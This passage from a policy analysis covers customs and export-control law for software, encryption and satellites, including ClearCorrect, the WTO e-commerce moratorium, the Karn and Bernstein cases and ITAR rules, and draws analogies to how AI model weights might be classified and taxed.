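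The majority has the better reading of a statute that Congress designed around ports and seizures, but Newman was right about the consequences. If a foreign developer infringed an American patent in producing a set of weights, the Commission might be able to stop a drive containing them, but not a download. The patent owner could still try an ordinary lawsuit, which the majority left open. The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case (Beise, 2016, *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission*).

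### What customs officers tax

The judges disagreed about patents, but neither side thought that ClearCorrect owed duty on its files. General Note 3(e) of the US tariff schedule exempts telecommunications transmissions. Customs headquarters nevertheless found, in a 1998 ruling that Newman quoted, that sending software into the country over the internet was "an importation of merchandise". The Court of International Trade later took a similar view, treating such transmissions as goods that owe no duty. The *ClearCorrect* majority thought they were not articles at all. An importer pays nothing on either view, but if transmissions are exempt goods, Congress could tax downloads by deleting the exemption, while if they are not articles, it might also have to change what the tariff covers.

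Most duties are a percentage of a good's value, which makes software on a disc hard to classify by its physical form alone. WTO rules normally base that value on the price the importer pays, and nearly all of the price of a disc of business software is for the software. In 1984, the customs valuation committee of the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, allowed governments to tax only the value of the carrier medium (the disc or tape), as long as the importer stated it separately from the value of the "data or instructions" on it. The committee's chairman explained that the buyer wants the software and the disc is incidental, and that no question of duty would arise if the seller sent the software by wire or satellite. The United States adopted the practice in 1985, and WTO members kept the option when they took over the valuation rules.

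The phrase "data or instructions" describes weights better than either of the main export control categories does. However, the 1984 decision excludes semiconductors, and articles that contain them, from the definition of a carrier medium. That mattered little when software came on tapes and floppy disks, but read literally, the exclusion covers flash drives and even hard disks, which have control chips. A government that applies the original wording strictly could charge duty on the full price of a model imported on one of these devices.

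### Indonesia's tariff lines for downloads

Indonesia went further and wrote tariff lines for files that arrive without a physical carrier. According to Jose's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, it is the only WTO member known to have done so. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia seeks to impose import duties on intangible goods* (2017) reported that the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, wanted to tax imports such as electronic books and software. A new Chapter 99, "Software and Other Digital Goods", took effect on 1 March 2018, with all duties set at zero. Digital Policy Alert's summary of Regulation 17/PMK.010/2018 lists the chapter's categories as operating systems, application software, multimedia, supporting or driver data, and a residual category for other digital products.

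Under the chapter notes from Indonesia's Ministry of Finance, software related to an imported machine is classified with the machine, even if it arrives separately, although updates for machines already in the country have their own line. A standalone model that a firm downloads would probably count as application software or fall into the residual category. The same model downloaded for an imported robot would be classified with the robot. This is a sensible way to treat machines whose important part is installed after they cross the border, but officials have to know which machine a file is for.

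Conventus Law (2019) noted that even with a zero duty, importers in Indonesia might owe 10 percent value-added tax and, generally, 2.5 percent income tax. Baker McKenzie's *Indonesia* explains that importers had no clear way to declare a file until a later regulation required a customs declaration for software sent electronically. BSA, a software industry group, objected to new paperwork for a tariff of zero percent, but the declarations would give officials the price and volume records they would need to raise the rate later. In 2025 Indonesia promised the United States that it would eliminate the tariff lines and suspend the declarations.

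### The moratorium and its expiry

Indonesia kept its rate at zero while a WTO moratorium discouraged a higher one. At a ministerial conference in Geneva on 20 May 1998, WTO members agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". The promise was temporary, and ministers usually renewed it at their conferences, about every two years. It lapsed after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 because wider talks had collapsed, but members later restored it. Jose describes it as soft law because no member could bring a WTO case solely for a breach of it.

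Members never defined "electronic transmissions", and three readings developed. Indonesia and some other developing countries held that the moratorium protected only the carrier, the "bits and bytes", so a government could tax the film or program it conveyed. This reverses the 1984 valuation option, which lets a government tax the carrier but not the content. A second reading covered products that people once bought in physical form, such as music and books, but not services. The broadest reading, which the United States and many other governments favor, covered the carrier and everything sent on it. The narrowest reading would have made the promise almost worthless, since the signal has hardly any value to tax. But the broadest reading worried governments that had deliberately kept some service markets closed and did not want to open them by accident.

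Renewing the moratorium became harder as more trade moved online. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal. The 2024 decision, which Third World Network quotes, extended the moratorium until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, "whichever is earlier", and set it to expire then.

That conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended early on 30 March 2026 with no decision on an extension. In USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US government blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to 31 December 2030 that 164 members supported. The WTO makes such decisions by consensus, so two objections were enough. Jose reports that Brazil and Turkey wanted the usual two-year renewal, while the United States wanted nearly five years to give businesses more certainty. The WTO's closing report, *MC14 concludes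 with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues*, gives the end of March as the moratorium's expiry date. Under the wording of the 2024 decision, it may have ended a day earlier, with the conference, but the difference seems to have no practical effect.

Talks continued in Geneva, and in May Turkey said it would not block a temporary extension, according to the WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14 negotiations*. Members still did not reach consensus. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, US Ambassador Barloon (2026) said that the American offer would expire at the end of that meeting. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the October meeting also ended without restoring the moratorium.

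No WTO-wide promise now stops a member from taxing electronic transmissions, but narrower promises cover much of the trade. Since 8 May 2026 the United States and a group of partners have pledged not to tax transmissions among themselves, and under their text a transmission "includes the content". *US & allies press WTO members on plurilateral e-com moratorium* (Kanth, 2026), a hostile account, lists 24 participants by July, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and quotes unnamed envoys who consider the arrangement a violation of WTO rules. A separate group of 67 members has an Agreement on Electronic Commerce with a similar ban. They have adopted interim arrangements to implement it, but other members have blocked its addition to the WTO's rules. In July Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported complaints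 about the legal basis of those arrangements. In October the United States criticized the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, and the European Union defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Many bilateral and regional trade agreements also contain bans.

### The revenue in dispute

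The best-known estimate comes from a 2019 study for UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, which put developing countries' potential loss of tariff revenue at about $10 billion a year. India and South Africa made it central to their case in the WTO paper *The E-Commerce Moratorium and Implications for Developing Countries* (2019). They argued that earlier studies had relied on trade in physical products like discs and books, while UNCTAD had tried to estimate the online trade itself. That is an advantage, because physical trade shrinks as downloads replace it. But most downloads aren't recorded at a border, so the online total is also an estimate. The result also depends on the assumed tariff, and many developing countries are legally allowed to charge far higher tariffs than they do.

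In an OECD paper also from 2019, Andrenelli and López González estimated a much smaller loss, well under 1 percent of government revenue. Jose summarizes the wider objection that duties would raise costs for local businesses that buy software and could reduce what those businesses pay in other taxes. Consumption taxes such as VAT would raise money more efficiently. Many developing countries reply that their tax systems are weak, and that the United States has threatened trade retaliation against special taxes on digital services. Some also want duties to protect young domestic firms, which a revenue estimate does not measure.

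The case for a large windfall looks weak, especially after the cost of collection, but these estimates are a poor guide to AI. They are based on films, printed matter, games, software and music, which people used to buy in physical form. Customers never bought access to a hosted AI model that way, so there is no earlier physical trade to extrapolate from.

### One set of weights, three routes

Suppose a Canadian developer charges a foreign customer $5 million to use a model for a year. The customer's country has a 10 percent duty on storage devices and has made no promise about electronic transmissions.

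If a developer sends model weights on a $200 solid-state drive, the customs officer classifies the drive under heading 8523. At a 10% duty, a government that taxes only the drive collects $20, while one that also taxes the $5 million licence for the weights collects $500,020. In the United States the ordinary duty on a solid-state drive is zero, so the choice matters only if the drive is subject to an additional tariff, such as one on goods from a particular country.

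If the customer downloads the weights, there is no physical drive to classify. The United States would charge no duty because of General Note 3(e), and Indonesia's Chapter 99 rate is zero. The customer's government is free to impose a duty, but it would first have to write a tariff line and decide when the import took place. It would also need a rule of origin, since the developer might have trained the model in Canada, had it fine-tuned in India and stored it on a server in Ireland. An open-weight model would be even harder to tax, because a percentage duty on a free download is zero unless officials assign the model a price.

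With hosted access, the weights stay in Canada and the customer receives only answers, so there is no imported model to classify under a tariff heading. How export controls treat the same arrangement is a separate question, which the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models brought into dispute. A government could try to charge customs duty on the answers as electronic transmissions, but the European Union has long maintained that transmissions can be services and that customs duties do not apply to services. VAT would be easier to apply. Fourteen WTO members argued, in a paper quoted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *WTO Debate over Electronic Transmissions*, that the moratorium never limited internal taxes such as VAT. A 10 percent VAT on the $5 million fee would raise $500,000, and a government could design the tax to raise the same amount if the model were delivered on a drive or by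 download.

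## Encryption software, from munition to dual-use item

In the 1990s, US export officials and programmers argued over what kind of thing an encryption program was, that is, a program that scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The officials never doubted that they could control a file. Until the end of 1996, the State Department kept strong encryption software on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and body armor. The Commerce Department now controls nearly all of it as a dual-use item, and most products can leave the country without an individual license.

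### The book and the diskette

In February 1994 Philip Karn, a networking engineer, asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier, was subject to its export rules. Part Five of the book printed the source code for several encryption algorithms. The department answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but said this did not extend to diskettes of the code. Karn then asked about a diskette with the same code. The department classified it as a defense article and rejected two appeals.

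Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the designation of defense articles, which he took to include both the wording of the list and an official's decision that a particular item fitted it. He also rejected Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed that the First Amendment protected the code, but found that the government was controlling the diskette because of what it could do on a computer, not because of the ideas in it. The government needed only a rational reason to treat the book and the diskette differently, and Richey found one in Karn's concession that using the code from the book took more time and effort.

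That was a real difference in 1996, but a weak basis for a lasting classification, since it shrinks as scanners improve.

Karn appealed, but the government moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department before the appeal was decided, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Karn v. Department of State*. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) later placed the same diskette under ECCN 5D002, the entry for encryption software, in *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997). Three of the programs only computed short fingerprints of data and would have been EAR99 by themselves. But Karn had asked about the whole diskette, and its encryption programs put all of it under 5D002. A customs officer might have classified a mixed set of goods by its essential character, but the export officials did not look for one.

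Karn also pointed out that the code was already public, in print and on the internet. The agency replied that it regulated encryption source code "for its functional capacity rather than for any possible informational value". It therefore treated the program much like an encryption machine and did not apply the usual exclusion for published software.

### Six thousand pages of PGP

Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It spread abroad, and the US government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann, which it dropped in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explained that the State Department had already cleared *Applied Cryptography*, and that readers could scan the pages back into a computer.

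Activists did this on a large scale with version 5. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported in 1997 that they had bought the source code in 12 printed volumes, totaling 6,000 pages, and taken it to Norway for scanning. About 80 volunteers corrected the scanned text until the program compiled, according to the mailing-list post *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997). A copy of the program, presumably exported illegally, had already turned up on a Dutch server, but the scanning gave Europeans a lawful one.

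Printing worked because programs are short. At a thousand numbers a page, a model with 70 billion weights would fill 70 million pages. But a low-rank correction of 65,536 numbers to a single grid of weights would fit on 66 pages.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to show that the export rules made little sense. The State Department controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a fingerprint that is hard to reverse. Snuffle's source code, which took up less than four printed pages, turned a hash function supplied by the user into an encryption system. It thus made a controlled product from an uncontrolled component, much as a small adapter can turn an ordinary AI model into a sensitive one.

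The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the program, and he sued in 1995. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that programmers intend source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as economists use graphs. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, which let the government stop speech before it was published. The export rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline once an application reached the President, and allowed no appeal to a court.

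Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that source code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt something, not discuss it. Fletcher accepted that code has a function but denied that this by itself removed its protection. The majority also kept its holding narrow and expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the opinion after a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case. The government then changed the regulations, and the appeals court returned the case to the trial court. Bernstein lost there in 2003 for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, reported that a government lawyer had told the court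 that officials would not enforce several portions of the new rules. A legal blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), describes a government strategy of easing the rules whenever judges seemed likely to strike them down. The timing is consistent with that account, although software companies were also pressing for change.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Commerce officials classified four of his five programs under 5D002. They cleared a printed chapter of his textbook but said that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained 5D002 software. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. He added that judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national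 security can outweigh the interest in speech. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules, without deciding whether the controls were valid.

A developer who wanted to publish controlled model weights could cite *Junger*, but the argument would be harder to make because both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas. Researchers share and study weights, but nobody reads them that way. Neither court decided whether the First Amendment protects files that only a machine can use.

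### Key lengths and the move to Commerce

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept only encryption items specifically designed or modified for military use on the Munitions List. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), exporters generally still needed a licence to send the transferred items anywhere except Canada. They could not rely on the exclusion for published software, the de minimis rule for small amounts of US content, or evidence that foreigners already sold similar products. Printed source code stayed outside the rules, but the agency reserved the option of controlling print that people could easily scan.

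The rules were less strict for products with short keys. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key and roughly 1,900 years to try every 64-bit key.

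Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could leave the encryption controls after a one-time review, which might take only seven days. Until the end of 1998, a manufacturer could also export 56-bit products if it promised to develop products with key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The manufacturer had to show progress every six months to renew this permission. Officials were using the rules to make companies redesign their products, which is the reverse of tariff engineering.

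The government dropped most of these controls in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length to private customers abroad after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporting terrorism. A company could start shipping 30 days after officials received its complete request, unless they objected. Companies could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post encryption source code for free public use, as long as they emailed the agency a copy or its internet address.

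Karn then let his case end as moot. The State Department had classified his diskette as a munition in 1994, and Commerce had made it a controlled dual-use item in 1997. By 2000 the code on it, which had not changed, was in effect freely exportable.

### Whether the controls bought time

Karn (2000), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, noted that the government still forbade export of the code on his diskette, although that code and more had been on foreign websites for years. Zimmermann said that PGP had become the most widely used email encryption software in the world, and he thought the investigation had made it more popular. The controls also caused problems at home. Fletcher quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which companies said they had reason to keep their complaints quiet because they were at the mercy of export officials.

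The government could defend the controls without showing that they kept encryption from everyone. A deputy director of the National Security Agency told the court in Karn's case that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information. Richey added that Karn could not genuinely dispute that more products would be available to those targets without the controls. This is a reasonable argument about ordinary users. They tend to rely on whatever security comes with their software and will not scan a book to get something better, and an intelligence agency benefits from every target who does the same.

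It is hard to tell how long the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. Clinton's order stated that officials could not discuss the availability of foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information, so outsiders could not check the main evidence. The controls clearly failed to keep strong encryption from people who wanted it, but they probably delayed its arrival in ordinary products abroad. That delay is inferred from how people use software rather than measured.

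A government that controls the export of AI weights would worry mainly about determined buyers, whom the encryption controls failed to stop. Foreign programmers could write their own versions of PGP because it used algorithms from the open academic literature. Controls on a closed model would have one advantage over those on encryption, because the weights are secret and a rival without them has to pay for training or distillation.

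### One app under the present rules

Suppose a company in Ohio makes a messaging app for phones that encrypts messages with a standard published cipher and a 256-bit key. The company did not design the app for military use, so it looks at the Commerce list.

It first checks what the encryption does and how strong it is. The main controls cover cryptography that keeps data confidential with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits. A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts the message. Other kinds of cryptography have their own thresholds, and an app that uses cryptography only to confirm a user's identity generally falls outside these controls. The messaging app's key is well over 56 bits.

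The company then considers the app's primary function. ECCN 5A002 describes encryption hardware, and 5D002 covers the corresponding software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, these entries generally cover an item only if it is mainly for information security, digital communications or networking, or computing and data storage. A messaging app is for communications, so it is covered. A piano-tuning app that encrypted its users' settings would probably not be.

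This exclusion came from a December 2009 decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export control lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identifying Encryption Items* explains that it removed many products whose encryption is only ancillary to their main function. BIS later rewrote the exclusion as a description of what the entry covers, without changing its scope.

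The entry also covers an item whose encryption serves a secondary function if a built-in component performs that encryption and would be controlled on its own. This rule is meant to stop companies from hiding an encryption product inside something else. BIS gives the example of a car whose only strong encryption is in a built-in mobile phone. If the phone qualifies as a mass-market product, it does not bring the car under 5A002. People still argue about the exclusion. Export Law Blog describes software engineers who insist that a program is not covered because it calls encryption routines in the operating system.

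The next step is the mass-market test. The public must be able to obtain the product without restriction through ordinary retail channels and install it without substantial help from the supplier, and users must not be able to change its encryption easily. The messaging app is free in an app store and meets these conditions, so it moves from 5D002 to 5D992. It can then go to most destinations without a licence. Since the app uses a standard cipher, the company can classify it without asking BIS.

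Once a company has properly classified a mass-market program, making it publicly available takes it outside the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives a free phone app as an example. Classification has to come first because published 5D002 software is not automatically treated the same way. If the company also publishes the app's source code, that is outside the EAR too. BIS used to require an email notice for such code, but since 2021 it has required one only for non-standard cryptography. That year it also dropped the annual report for most mass-market products, so the Ohio company files nothing for its free app.

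Now suppose the company sells a version to banks, and its engineers spend weeks installing it at each one. This version fails the mass-market test and stays under 5D002. The company can still export it under License Exception ENC, a standing permission that replaces individual licences. A flowchart from the Bureau of Industry and Security sorts these products by the paperwork they need:

- Some transfers, such as those to a US company's own foreign subsidiaries, require no submission.
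- For ordinary products, the exporter classifies the item and lists it in an annual self-classification report. The bank version would normally go here.
- For more sensitive products, the exporter must send BIS a classification request. If the company replaced the standard cipher with a secret one of its own, it would have to do this.
- For the most sensitive group, the exporter must also report its sales twice a year.

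The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved toward this system gradually. An October 2000 rule (Federal Register, 2000) let exporters classify some encryption products themselves for the first time. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) removed a 30-day wait and the twice-yearly sales reports for less sensitive items.

### Which parts would work for AI

An engineer can look up key length in a product's specifications, and an official can check it. A badly designed cipher can be weak even with a long key, but a short key always limits a product's strength, so officials could release 40-bit software without worrying that a clever design had made it unbreakable. An AI model also has countable features, such as its number of weights, but none of them limits what it can do as firmly. A small model may outperform an older one many times its size, and fine-tuning can give a model a sensitive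 ability without adding weights.

Key length has also become less useful for classifying encryption. Nearly every modern product uses keys longer than 56 bits, so the threshold mostly excludes obsolete products. Officials now sort products mainly by what they do, how companies sell them and who buys them.

The primary-function exclusion would help classify products that contain AI. A piano-tuning app with a small built-in model is still for tuning pianos, so a rule based on the encryption entry could exclude it unless the model would be controlled on its own. A general-purpose model has no primary function to test, and a user can give it a new task by typing a sentence. Agent software built for one job, such as booking travel, is easier to classify, but a general-purpose agent raises the same difficulty as a general-purpose model.

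An annual report would be the easiest part of the encryption rules to copy. An AI developer could list its models, what they were trained from and how it had classified them. Deciding when a changed model needs another review would be harder. Under the 2000 rules, a company that had changed only the key length of a reviewed encryption product could send a letter certifying this instead of requesting another review. There is no similarly simple test for fine-tuning, because its purpose is to change how the model behaves.

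Reports also come after the export. That is acceptable for a messaging app that officials have already decided to let almost anyone have, but a report the following year would come too late if they wanted to keep a model's weights from a particular country.

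## Communications satellites and the treatment of controlled parts

Under the encryption rules, a car does not become an encryption product just because it has an ordinary mobile phone built in. The rules for satellites were much stricter between 1999 and 2014, when a single American chip could bring a $200 million French satellite under the control of the US State Department. Congress had put commercial communications satellites, which relay television, calls and data, on the Munitions List along with their parts, and the export rules for that list still apply to a part after it is built into another product.

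### Between the State and Commerce Departments

Before 1992 the State Department controlled everything related to satellite manufacturing, according to The Space Review. That year the government moved purely commercial communications satellites to the Commerce list, and in 1996 President Clinton moved most of the others.

Also in 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite made by the American company Loral, failed at launch. Hoffner (2020) describes the aftermath in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a commentary for a Washington think tank. An insurance broker wanted to know the cause before it would insure more Chinese launches, so the launch company set up a review committee with experts from Loral and its competitor Hughes, but no one from the US government. Loral's Commerce licence covered the satellite but not data about the rocket. Congress investigated because a satellite launcher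 has much in common with a ballistic missile, and a House committee concluded that Loral and Hughes had performed a defense service without a licence.

The violations mainly concerned the rocket, but the U.S. Congress responded by reclassifying the satellites. Section 1513 of *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* transferred "all satellites and related items" on the Commerce list to the Munitions List. The Department of State (1999) put the change into effect on 15 March 1999. The president could still move other dual-use items between the lists, but not satellites.

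Congress took 14 years to restore that power. In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that some satellites were not critical to national security and contained no technology unique to the United States. The defense authorization act for 2013 let the president move such satellites, and most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce list on 10 November 2014. The act also banned their export to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, according to *Space Export Controls Update* (Wolf 2014), a Commerce Department presentation. The move therefore helped companies sell to allies but not to China.

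When the Department of State rewrote the Munitions List, it preferred to control satellites by what they can do, not by who uses them. It refused to exempt amateur radio satellites as a group. It also kept most imaging satellites with an aperture above 0.35 meters on the list, although companies complained that this threshold was out of date. In October 2024, BIS proposed taking over export controls on more spacecraft from the State Department, including some that can refuel others. It sent another rule on space exports to the White House for review in June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

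### One part or a quarter of the value

Under the ITAR, the State Department's export rules, a defense article generally remains a defense article after someone builds it into another product, whatever the part's price. Lawyers call this the see-through rule, because officials look through the product to the parts inside. Learn Export Compliance's *Thales Builds ITAR-Free Satellite for China Avoiding ITAR Components* explains that a foreign satellite with even one ITAR part needed State Department approval to go to China, which the department would not give. A 2008 US diplomatic cable, in Scoop's *Cablegate*, applies the same ban to satellites sent to China only to be launched for another country.

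The Commerce Department's de minimis rule is based on value. The foreign manufacturer calculates

$$\text{US share} = \frac{\text{value of controlled US content}}{\text{value of the finished product}} \times 100\%$$

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734*, the manufacturer first finds the ECCN of each US part. It then counts a part as controlled only if sending it to the product's destination would require a licence. The finished product is subject to the EAR if the controlled US share exceeds the threshold for that destination, usually 25 percent.

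According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, the de minimis threshold for most satellite parts is 25 percent for most destinations but zero for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A law firm explains in *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* that the zero threshold applies if such a country will control or launch the satellite.

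Suppose a French company builds a $200 million satellite for a customer in Brazil and plans to launch it from French Guiana. If the satellite contains $30 million of controlled US parts, the US share is 15 percent and the satellite is outside the EAR. With $56 million, the share is 28 percent, and the company must follow US rules on where the satellite may go. If the company moves the launch to China, a single $5,000 satellite part from the Commerce list brings the satellite under the EAR. Under the see-through rule, a $5,000 part from the Munitions List would require State Department approval in all of these cases.

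The de minimis rule is much easier on foreign manufacturers, but it measures US content by price, which is a poor guide to how sensitive a part is. A French company could bring the US share down from 28 percent to below 25 percent by choosing a more expensive French antenna, without removing any American parts. The see-through rule prevents this, but it treats a cheap bracket like an advanced sensor if both are on the list. This was a serious drawback after 1999 because the Munitions List covered satellite parts in general.

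### Satellites marketed as "ITAR-free"

European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. Alcatel Space began marketing a satellite without ITAR parts in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. The 2008 cable lists three satellites built for China on the company's Spacebus 4000 design, the first of which was launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

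The State Department doubted the label but had trouble checking it. When it investigated another satellite, W3C, Thales invoked a French law that bars disclosing certain information to foreign authorities, according to Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over “ITAR-Free” Satellite*.

In August 2013 Thales gave up the claim. In a statement that SpaceNews published in full, the company blamed American suppliers, saying they had misclassified defense articles as commercial or dual-use parts since about 2000. It had previously accused the State Department of adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to stop its sales to China.

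One of the suppliers was Aeroflex, a New York company that made electronics that could withstand radiation in space. SpaceNews reported that Aeroflex had relied on Commerce Department guidance to classify its products, although only the State Department could decide whether they were on the Munitions List. When the State Department ruled that one circuit was a defense article, Aeroflex did not apply the ruling to similar products. Between 2001 and 2003, it sent 100 custom chips to France for the Spacebus 4000, which later launched from China. The State Department accused Aeroflex of 158 violations and argued that the chips had given China more reliable satellites. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine, half of it suspended.

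Less than a year later, the State Department moved radiation-hardened circuits to the Commerce list. The case had depended heavily on a classification that officials were already planning to change, although the change would not have made the Chinese launches legal, because the ban on China remained. The case also shows the weakness of any "free of controlled parts" label, since Thales had to trust every supplier's own classification.

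### How much the controls cost

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), conducted with the Commerce Department, concluded that the ITAR had damaged American competitiveness. The US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue had fallen from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. Companies attributed an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to the ITAR process.

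The Commerce Department followed up with a much larger survey that companies were legally required to answer. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 995 of the 3,780 respondents had used the export control system for space products, and 35 percent of those said they had lost sales because of it. They put their total losses from 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion. Most had lost less than $2 million each, while two estimated that they had lost more than $100 million.

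The survey was mandatory, so it also covered companies without complaints. But respondents only chose a range for their losses, and the Bureau totaled the bottoms and tops of those ranges separately. A company also cannot know whether it would have won a contract under different rules. Nelson, presenting data from the same survey, reported that space-related sales outside the United States rose from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012. The estimated losses equal about 5 to 9 percent of those sales over the four years.

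Some of the lost business came from confusion about the rules. One large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it found the rules hard to decipher, even though the customer said the parts were not controlled. Another 336 respondents said they had avoided exporting products subject to the ITAR, often because the rules were too complex or foreign customers did not want to deal with them. One company had set up a full production line in France to serve all its customers outside the United States.

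Breaking Defense cites an industry estimate, from the Aerospace Industries Association, of $21 billion in lost satellite manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009. That is about $2 billion a year, four to eight times the annual rate in the Commerce survey.

Hoffner thinks the harm is often overstated. The US market share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, when the satellites were still under the ITAR. The earlier fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. Europe and China also had their own reasons to build up a space industry. And because the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the order, many of the satellites counted in 1996–1998 were ordered when, in Hoffner's account, the ITAR still applied.

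The last point is weaker than it looks, because the government had begun moving commercial satellites to the Commerce list in 1992. The recovery is better evidence that the ITAR did not cause the whole decline, although the manufacturing revenue figures may include satellites that the US government bought. American companies probably did lose sales because of the controls, especially parts suppliers whose foreign customers could buy elsewhere, but the market share figures do not show how many sales they lost.

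### What "specially designed" means

Many control list entries cover a product and any parts "specially designed" for it. For years the rules generally left the phrase undefined, so exporters could not easily tell whether an ordinary part became sensitive when used in a satellite. The Commerce Department published a definition in the Federal Register (2013) that took effect that October. It has two steps, which officials call "catch" and "release".

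The catch is broad. It covers an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function described in the entry. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item. The second test usually determines whether a part is caught. For a finished product, only the first test applies, and there is no separate release step, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs*.

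A part that meets either test is still not specially designed if any of six releases applies:

1. The government has formally determined that it is EAR99 or belongs under a control that does not use the phrase "specially designed".
2. It is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or similar minor part.
3. It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part used in a product that has reached production and is either unlisted or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.
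4. Its developer knew that it was for use both in listed products and in unlisted or lightly controlled ones.
5. Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. Its developer knew that it was for unlisted products, alone or together with ones controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that turns a satellite. When the motor speeds up the wheel, the satellite rotates the other way. Suppose a Colorado company designs one for commercial communications satellites. The State Department has confirmed that its control on a related device, the control moment gyroscope, does not cover reaction wheels. The company therefore checks ECCN 9A515, the Commerce entry that covers these satellites and parts specially designed for them.

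The wheel is a component for use in a listed satellite, so it is caught. The second release covers the bolts that hold the wheel in place, but not the wheel itself. The third would apply if an equivalent wheel were already in production for an unlisted product, such as a camera stabilizer. The fourth would apply if the company had developed the wheel from the start for both satellites and stabilizers, and had records from that time to prove it. If the company developed the wheel only for satellites and no other release applies, the wheel stays under 9A515.

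The officials who reformed the lists wanted objective measurements instead of "design intent-based criteria". The list of releases only partly achieves this, because the last three releases depend on what the developer knew. Two identical wheels can be classified differently because their makers had different plans, as with Ford's vans. The exporter at least knows which records it will need and can start keeping them before it builds anything.

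### When the whole takes the class of the part

The 2014 satellite rules handle controlled parts in another way. A commercial satellite on the Commerce list normally stays there even if it contains parts from the Munitions List. It moves to the Munitions List only if those parts make it one of the kinds of spacecraft described there.

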